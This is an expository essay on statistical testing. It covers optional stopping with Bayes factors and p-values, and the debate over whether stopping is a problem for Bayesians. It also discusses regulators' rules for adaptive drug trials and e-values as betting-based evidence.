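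In the essay *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, Yudkowsky simulated up to 500 flips of a fair coin. The p-value fell below 0.05 at some point in 30% of runs and below 0.01 in 9%. The likelihood ratio favoring a coin that lands heads 55% of the time over a fair coin reached 20 in 3.2% of runs and 100 in 0.3%, within the bounds of 5% and 1%. In the running example, the chance that BF10 reaches 10 at any of the five looks is less than 2%.

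The standard frequentist remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look. With five equally spaced looks, rejecting only when p is below about 0.016 brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%. But the researcher has to plan the looks in advance, whereas the bound on the Bayes factor also covers unplanned looks.

### When the null hypothesis contains unknowns

The proof used a single probability for each sequence under H0. A composite null gives one only after the analyst averages over a prior, so the bound holds only on average over that prior. The error rate can be much higher at some parameter values within the null.

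A test of direction shows how large the difference can be. Suppose we test whether a mean is at most 0 (the null) or above 0 (the alternative), using a very wide prior that is symmetric around 0. The Bayes factor BF10 is then (1 − p)/p, where p is the one-sided p-value, so a BF10 of 39 corresponds to p = 0.025. The bound of 1/39, or 2.6%, holds on average because the prior places most of the null's means far below 0, where such a result almost never occurs. If the mean is exactly 0, though, this Bayes factor is as vulnerable to optional stopping as the p-value. Five looks raise the false alarm rate to about 7%, and with unlimited looks BF10 is certain to reach 39.

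The null in a t-test is also composite, because the spread σ is unknown, but here the bound holds for every σ. With the usual prior, 1/σ, multiplying all the readings by the same number doesn't change the Bayes factor. It depends only on the ratios between readings, and under the null those ratios have the same distribution for every σ. The error rate is therefore the same for every σ, so a bound on the average rate is also a bound on each one. Hendriksen and colleagues prove this for any proper prior on the effect size, and for other models with a similar symmetry.

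The stopping rule must also have this symmetry. "Stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20" does, but "stop when the squared readings add up to 20" doesn't, because changing the units would change when the study ends. Comparisons of two proportions have no such symmetry. Their null hypothesis is that the proportions are equal, with the shared value left unspecified, and the t-test's guarantee does not carry over.

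### Is stopping "no problem for Bayesians"?

In 2014 Jeffrey Rouder argued that optional stopping is no problem for Bayes factors, and recommended it in practice. He simulated 20,000 experiments with a true mean of 0 and 20,000 with true means drawn from the alternative's prior, a standard normal distribution. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 readings. The reported odds were still accurate. Among experiments that ended with odds of 5 to 1 for an effect, real effects were about five times as common as true nulls. This has to happen because each dataset with a Bayes factor of 5 is five times as probable under the alternative as under the null, so the ratio is still 5 when such datasets are grouped together.

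de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated the simulation and then stopped drawing the true effects from the prior. In one version, a new fertiliser always raised the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. They used the default t-test with a Cauchy prior. With a fixed sample of 10, the reported odds were roughly right. With optional stopping, experiments that ended early reported much higher odds for an effect than were justified.

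Suppose that in the running example the prior standard deviation is 1 but every real effect is 0.2. To reach a BF10 of 10 after only five readings, the average must be 1.24 away from zero. Means of that size are quite plausible under the prior, so the result counts as strong evidence. But a true mean of 0.2 produces such an average only 1.7 times as often as a true mean of 0, so the correct odds are 1.7 to 1. With a fixed sample of 100, a BF10 of 10 understates the evidence, and the correct odds are about 30 to 1. The prior is wrong in both cases, but optional stopping makes the error more harmful because it selects early, extreme results, and the prior makes these look like stronger evidence than they are.

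A subjective Bayesian can answer that the remedy is a better prior. Someone who really expects effects to follow a standard normal distribution should also expect Rouder's result to hold. De Heide and Grünwald agree, but doubt that many users believe their priors in this sense. They asked several Bayesians who use Jeffreys's prior for an unknown probability whether they would accept a bet that is favourable under that prior. The bet wins 11 cents if the probability is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and loses a dollar if it is within 0.01 of one half. Most refused. The subjectivists de Finetti and Savage also warned that a person's prior is only vaguely right, which makes it important to know what happens when the prior is a little wrong.

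Optional stopping can still work well for someone who cares only about long-run errors. De Heide and Grünwald describe a simulation study of the default t-test by Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues. The researcher takes at least 20 observations, then stops when the Bayes factor reaches 7 for either hypothesis. If the true effect is at least 0.3 standard deviations, this rule misses it less than 4% of the time. It also needs considerably fewer observations on average than a standard t-test with the same error rates. These figures come from frequentist simulations, so they hold whether or not one believes the prior.

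### Priors that change with the plan

The stopping plan matters when the default prior depends on the design of the experiment, as Jeffreys's prior does. If six flips were planned and the result was HHHHHT, Jeffreys's prior gives a BF10 of 1.3. If the plan was to stop at the first tail, the same result has no usable Bayes factor, because Jeffreys's rule then produces an improper prior.

A popular default prior for regression coefficients has a similar problem because it depends on the values of the explanatory variable. De Heide and Grünwald imagine a researcher who gives 20 pots of wheat different doses of fertiliser and plans to add 20 more. After adding three, the researcher wants to check the results. The prior for 23 pots differs from the prior for 40, and the method doesn't determine which one to use. Using the prior for the current number of pots changes the alternative hypothesis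 every time a pot is added, while the prior for 40 would turn out to have been wrong if the researcher later got money for more pots.

Hendriksen and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods with such priors are not valid under optional stopping in any sense. For priors fixed in advance, they distinguish exploratory work, where it may be enough that the odds keep their meaning under optional stopping, from a trial that decides whether a medicine reaches the market. For such a trial, most researchers would want an error guarantee that holds for every version of the null, not just on average over a prior chosen partly for convenience.

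### Crossing a threshold on purpose

Commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether someone can manipulate a Bayes factor by choosing when to stop. One compared it to a casino where every bet is fair and a regulator approves a drug if its maker multiplies its stake by ten. No strategy makes money on average, but the maker can raise its chance of approval to 10% by betting boldly, though it will usually lose everything. A more cautious maker might never reach the target. Another commenter replied that if the maker reports all the data truthfully, only the likelihood ratio matters, not the maker's motives.

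Both points are correct. A reader with a sound prior who updates on all the data will not be misled on average, whatever the stopping plan. But a fixed approval threshold gives companies an incentive to aim for it. In the running example, BF10 reaches 10 for about 0.2% of true nulls with a single look at 100 readings, and repeated looks can push that rate towards the limit of 10%. The error rate for an unadjusted p-value has no such limit.

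Selective reporting is a worse problem, and it harms both Bayes factors and p-values. Suppose someone flips a fair coin ten times and reports only four of the heads. A reader who takes HHHH as the complete data and uses a uniform prior gets a BF10 of 3.2 for a biased coin. If 20 companies each test a useless drug and each has a 5% chance of reaching a Bayes factor of 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A journal that publishes only the successes will then report strong evidence for a useless drug. A Bayesian can include the selection in the likelihood, as Bartoš and colleagues did with Bem's experiments, but that requires a model of how many results went unpublished.

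Choosing among analyses has the same effect. The essay with the coin simulation cites a medical trial for which different analysts reported p-values of 0.001, 0.051, 0.083, 0.28 and 0.62. Bayesian analysts who could choose the prior, the outcome and the statistical model after seeing the data would have similar freedom.

### What drug regulators require

Regulators see the results of many trials from companies that profit from approval, so they take long-run error rates seriously. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines for drug regulators. Its draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, which members endorsed in June 2025, covers trials that may stop early or change their design because of interim results. The same principles apply to frequentist and Bayesian trials. Under the draft, companies should specify the number and timing of interim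 analyses and the stopping rules before the trial begins, and an independent committee should review the unblinded results.

ICH says that controlling false positive conclusions about a drug's benefits is an essential part of regulatory decisions. Trials usually do this by limiting the Type I error rate, though ICH's draft allows other approaches if the reasons are clear and the conclusions robust. ICH also warns that trials that stop early for success tend to overestimate the benefit, because they stop when the data are extreme. Berry Consultants, which designs Bayesian trials, welcomed the draft but objected to its cautionary tone and to how it ties Bayesian methods to the use of outside data.

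The US Food and Drug Administration went into more detail in a draft of January 2026, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It expects most Bayesian trials to define success by a posterior probability:

P(d > a | data) > c

Here d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the required probability. One option is to choose c so that the one-sided Type I error rate stays at 2.5%, the usual limit for frequentist trials. The FDA considers this approach suitable for complex adaptive designs and for priors that contain little information.

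The alternative is to take the posterior probability at face value. This requires a prior that accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, and the company and the agency must agree that the trial need not meet the usual error limit. The company then calculates how often its positive conclusions would be correct under several plausible assumptions about the drug, including pessimistic ones. Here the "false positive" rate is the share of positive conclusions that are wrong, not the share of useless drugs that pass. In either case the company must specify and justify the prior in advance, and a prior that uses outside data needs a stronger justification. Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent *C. difficile* infection, passed such a review. Its main trial used a Bayesian model that included data from an earlier trial, and the agency approved the product in 2022.

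A subjective Bayesian might object to the first option because it makes a trial's success depend on earlier analyses that changed nothing. With a flat prior and one analysis, c = 0.975 gives a Type I error rate of 2.5%. With five equally spaced analyses, the same c gives a rate of about 7%, and c has to rise to about 0.992 to bring it back to 2.5%. A trial that ends with a 98% probability of benefit would therefore succeed if the company had planned one analysis but fail if it had planned five, even with identical data.

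Strict calibration can also cancel the prior's effect. The doctor expected the drug to raise temperature by 0.3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With this prior and 100 readings, requiring a 97.5% posterior probability of an increase gives a Type I error rate of 4.2%. To reduce that rate to 2.5%, the regulator would have to raise the required probability, c, to 0.985. The trial would then succeed for the same data as a frequentist test without a prior, so the doctor's knowledge would not affect the decision. FDA recognises this difficulty and says that the usual error limit may not be appropriate when a trial borrows outside information.

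The regulator's best argument for limiting errors is that the company proposing the prior has an interest in the result, and the limit protects patients if the prior is too optimistic. FDA also suggests a sceptical prior, which gives large benefits a low probability, as an alternative to changing the threshold at each look. Such a prior pulls early, extreme results towards zero, so a trial needs stronger data to stop early. A subjective Bayesian could accept this prior if it reflects their actual beliefs, for example because similar drugs have failed. If the company just adjusts the prior until simulations show an error rate of 2.5%, the prior serves as a frequentist correction.

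## Do e-values combine the strengths of both?

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis as the winnings from a bet. It is the value of a nonnegative statistic E whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the null hypothesis allows. Statisticians used such statistics for decades without a common name and have studied them systematically only since about 2019. E-values can use a prior, as a Bayes factor does, and still limit false rejections for every parameter value in the null, as a significance test does.

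### Betting against a coin

Suppose someone claims that a coin is fair. A sceptic starts with $1 and, before each toss, spends all the money on tickets that cost $1 each and pay $1.50 for heads or 50 cents for tails. If the coin is fair, each ticket pays $1 on average. The coin lands HHHHHT, the sequence from Yudkowsky's dialogue. The sceptic's money grows to $7.59 after five heads and falls to $3.80 after the tail, so the e-value is 3.8.

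These tickets suit someone who thinks the chance of heads is 3/4, and the e-value is the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis against a fair coin. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) shows that every bet at fair odds implies an alternative hypothesis in this way, even if the bettor had none in mind.

A large e-value is unlikely when the null hypothesis is true. If E reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would raise its average above 1. A researcher who rejects when E is at least 1/α therefore has a Type I error rate of at most α.

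The sceptic's running total is an e-process, which means that its average value when the researcher stops is at most 1 under the null, whatever the stopping rule. The 1/k bound for repeated looks therefore applies to it. In the simulation with 100 looks, Patra and Jha got 2.2% false positives with an e-value method, compared with 37.6% for unadjusted p-values. Separate e-values for each sample size don't always form an e-process, because a researcher could choose to stop at a large one, which can raise the average above 1.

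Researchers can combine e-values from separate studies by multiplying them, which corresponds to the sceptic reinvesting the winnings. *E-values as statistical evidence*, by Ben Chugg, Aaditya Ramdas and Peter Grünwald, describes a trial of 50 patients in which a promising p-value of 0.1 leads the boss to pay for 30 more patients. Standard methods for combining p-values fail here, because they assume that the second study would have taken place whatever the first found. If the two studies gave e-values of 4 and 6, the combined e-value would be 24.

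If the studies share data, researchers can average the e-values instead. Shafer imagines a scientist who bets $1 on each of 20 chemicals and wins $20 on the last one. She has only recovered her total stake, so her overall e-value is 1.

### Which Bayes factors are e-values?

With a point null, every Bayes factor with a proper prior is an e-value. Its average under the null is

∫ [p(x | H1) / p(x | H0)] p(x | H0) dx = ∫ p(x | H1) dx = 1

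In the running example, a bet based on a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 turns $1 into $2.20. With a standard deviation of 1, it leaves 72 cents.

With a composite null, most Bayes factors average 1 over the prior on the null but not at every value the null allows. *Safe Testing* proves that, under mild conditions, each prior on the alternative has a matching prior on the null that makes the Bayes factor an e-value. The matching prior brings the null's predictions as close as possible to the alternative's in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

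Using the matching prior can change the result a lot. In a test of whether the mean is at most 0 or above 0, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives odds of 42 to 1 in favour of a positive mean. The matching prior puts all the null's probability on exactly 0, and the e-value is then only 1.4. Casella and Berger doubted that such a prior could be impartial, but the error guarantee requires this prior.

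Bayesians may find this hard to accept, because the prior on the null no longer expresses anyone's beliefs. In *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, Bon and Robert (2024) welcome a way to derive priors from frequentist principles, but doubt that the matching prior is useful for inference if it puts all its probability on a single point. They also ask how to compute this prior in general.

### What a wrong prior costs

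The prior on the alternative can be badly wrong without raising the error rate above α. What suffers is the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the laboratory bets on a mean of μ. Each reading x then multiplies its money by exp(μx − μ²/2). If the true mean is θ, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

μθ − μ²/2 per reading

which is largest when μ = θ. The table shows roughly how many readings the laboratory needs, on average, to turn $1 into $20 when the true mean is 0.2.

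| Bet | Average number of readings |
|---|---|
| Mean of 0.2 | 155 |
| Mean of 0.3 | 210 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 260 |
| Mean of 0.4 | No limit, because the average growth is zero |

All these bets have the same 5% limit on false rejections, so subject knowledge can make them more efficient but isn't needed to make them valid. This suits a regulator who distrusts a company's prior, because an over-optimistic prior mainly reduces the company's own chance of showing a real benefit. *Safe Testing* adds that a second team can use a different prior from the first and still multiply the two e-values.

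The guarantee holds only if the laboratory chooses its bet before seeing the data it bets on and the null model is correct. If the readings are not independent, for example, the tickets may no longer be fairly priced.

Even a well-designed e-value needs stronger data than a standard test. With a single analysis of 100 readings, the usual 5% test rejects at z = 1.96. An e-value designed for that sample size and level reaches 20 at z = 2.72, and one based on a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 reaches it at z = 3.27. For the same average, going from 1.96 to 2.72 takes almost twice as many readings. Stopping early can save much of this extra data. In preliminary experiments with t-tests, *Safe Testing* found that e-values designed for power needed about as much data on average as the standard test, because the researcher could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

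### Converting between e-values and p-values

The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid but usually conservative p-value. In the running example, the e-value of 2.2 gives a p-value of 0.45, whereas the ordinary p-value is 0.046.

The inverse of a p-value is not an e-value. A bet that paid 1/p would have an infinite average under the null, because the bettor would need to know p in advance to place it. Converting a p-value requires a calibrator, a function that shrinks 1/p until its average is at most 1. One family is

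κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

Sellke and colleagues used the same family to find the strongest evidence a p-value can represent. Their bound of 2.5 for p = 0.05 is not an e-value, because calculating it involves choosing the best κ after p is known.

Shafer prefers the rule 1/√p − 1, only because it is easy to remember. It converts p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 to e-values of 3.5, 9.0 and 13.1. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) shows that essentially the only rule for converting an e-value E back to a p-value is to take 1/E, capped at 1. Converting a p-value of 0.01 to an e-value and back therefore gives 0.11.

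*Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (2019) calls these conversions "crude". They understate the evidence most when it is strong. If 100 readings give a p-value of one in a million, Shafer's rule converts it to an e-value of 999, but a bet based on a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 would have produced an e-value of about 14,000 from the same readings.

### Choosing the level after seeing the data

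A researcher who picks α after seeing a p-value loses the guarantee on the Type I error rate. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows that e-values allow researchers to choose α after seeing the data if the aim is to limit average losses.

Imagine health officials who are testing a vaccine. If it does not work well enough, vaccinating everyone over 60 wastes 20 units, vaccinating everyone over 40 wastes 100, and vaccinating the whole population wastes 500. The officials will accept an average loss of 1 unit when the null hypothesis is true. With only the first option, acting when p is at most 0.05 meets this limit, since 5% of 20 is 1. If they also take the more drastic actions when p is at most 0.01 and 0.002, the average loss rises to

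0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

With an e-value E, they take the most drastic action whose potential loss is at most E. If E is 120, they can vaccinate everyone over 40 but not the whole population. Under the null, their loss never exceeds E and E averages at most 1, so their average loss is at most 1. This remains true even if they think of the options only after seeing the result. Grünwald proves that every decision rule with this guarantee amounts to using some e-value.

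The guarantee covers the average loss over all tests of true nulls, so more than 1% of the findings with an e-value of 100 or more can be false. If a field tested 1,000 useless vaccines and no useful ones, it could expect at most ten such findings, and all of them would be false. Grünwald notes that controlling the share of false findings at each reported level requires prior probabilities that people can fully trust. E-values therefore make it safe to choose α late only in a limited sense, and 1/E is not the probability that the null is true.

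### A comparison on 21 criteria

*E-values as statistical evidence*, which the philosophy journal *Synthese* has accepted, lists 21 properties that different schools want from a measure of evidence. These eight are the most relevant to choosing between Bayes factors and p-values. The likelihood ratio column is for two point hypotheses.

| Property | p-value | Likelihood ratio | Subjective Bayes factor | Objective Bayes factor | E-value |
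|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on the analyst | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Means the same in any sample size | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Favours the true hypothesis as data accumulate | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some do |
| Can test one hypothesis without a rival | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Limits long-run error rates | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
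| Combines studies when early results decide whether to continue | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does not depend on why a study stopped | No | Yes | Yes | No | Some do |

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, who all help to develop e-values, warn that the list is "not a scorecard". The schools disagree about which properties matter. A subjective Bayesian does not want evidence to be independent of the analyst, and a likelihoodist rejects testing a hypothesis without a rival. The table also underrates Bayes factors in one respect, because Bayes factors limit false rejections of a point null and of the null in a t-test. "Some do" means that a suitable e-value exists, which doesn't help a reader whose study used a different one.

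The fourth row shows the clearest gain over Bayes factors. If a compression program such as zip shortens a supposedly random string of bits by ten bits, the e-value against randomness is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, even if nobody believes that the program describes how the string arose.

### Many bets on the same data

The main weakness of e-values is that a single problem has many of them. All the bets in the table are valid for the running example:

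| Bet | Value of $1 after the 100 readings |
|---|---|
| Pays $20 if p is at most 0.05, otherwise nothing | $20 |
| Pays 1/√p − 1 | $3.70 |
| Pays −ln p | $3.10 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 0.2 | $2.20 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | $0.72 |
| Pays $100 if p is at most 0.01, otherwise nothing | $0 |

The all-or-nothing bets are ordinary significance tests. *Bentkus-type asymptotic e-values* (2026) explains that these bets give the highest power at a chosen level, whereas researchers who want a graded measure of evidence usually maximise the average logarithm of E under the alternative. Maximising this average suits a series of studies, because e-values multiply and their logarithms add. But it again requires an alternative, and Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald concede that statisticians agree less about this goal than error statisticians do about power. Unless researchers register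 the bet in advance, they could pick the most impressive line of the table afterwards.

Sander Greenland, who defends p-values as measures of surprise, presses this objection in *There are natural scores* (2021). He asks what singles out one betting score from the countless mathematical possibilities, and proposes −ln p, which is the surprise in bits expressed in different units. It averages exactly 1 under the null, so it is a valid e-value. But it is a very weak bet, reaching 20 only when p is about two in a billion. Greenland also asks what a score means when the background assumptions are in doubt, as they often are outside randomised experiments. A large e-value, like a small p-value, may then reflect a broken protocol rather than a false null.

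A small e-value doesn't necessarily support the null. A bettor who never bets the dollar has an e-value of 1 whatever the data, and one who bets on a mean of 1 in the running example loses almost everything. This is strong evidence against a mean of 1 compared with 0, but it doesn't make 0 more plausible than 0.2. A small e-value supports the null only relative to a specific alternative that someone takes seriously, and only if its inverse is an e-value against that alternative. A researcher who wants evidence for no effect therefore has to defend a prior, as with any Bayes factor.

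Multiplying e-values also creates a problem for Bayesians because, as Bon and Robert point out, the product is not generally a coherent Bayes factor. When the laboratory split its readings into two batches of 50, the two Bayes factors multiplied to the overall one only because the second batch started from the first batch's posterior. If two teams both start from the original prior, the product is 0.14, compared with 0.72 for all 100 readings together. The product limits errors either way, but as a measure of evidence it depends on how the researchers divided the work.

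An error statistician like Mayo would also ask which effect sizes the data rule out. Intervals built from e-values can show this, but they are wider than standard ones. In the running example, the 95% interval based on the e-value designed for this sample size runs from −0.07 to 0.47, while the standard interval runs from 0.004 to 0.396. Grünwald considers the extra width worth accepting because the interval remains valid under unplanned stopping and late decisions. He acknowledges, however, that for many common regression models, statisticians have not yet developed e-values that are both powerful and quick to compute.
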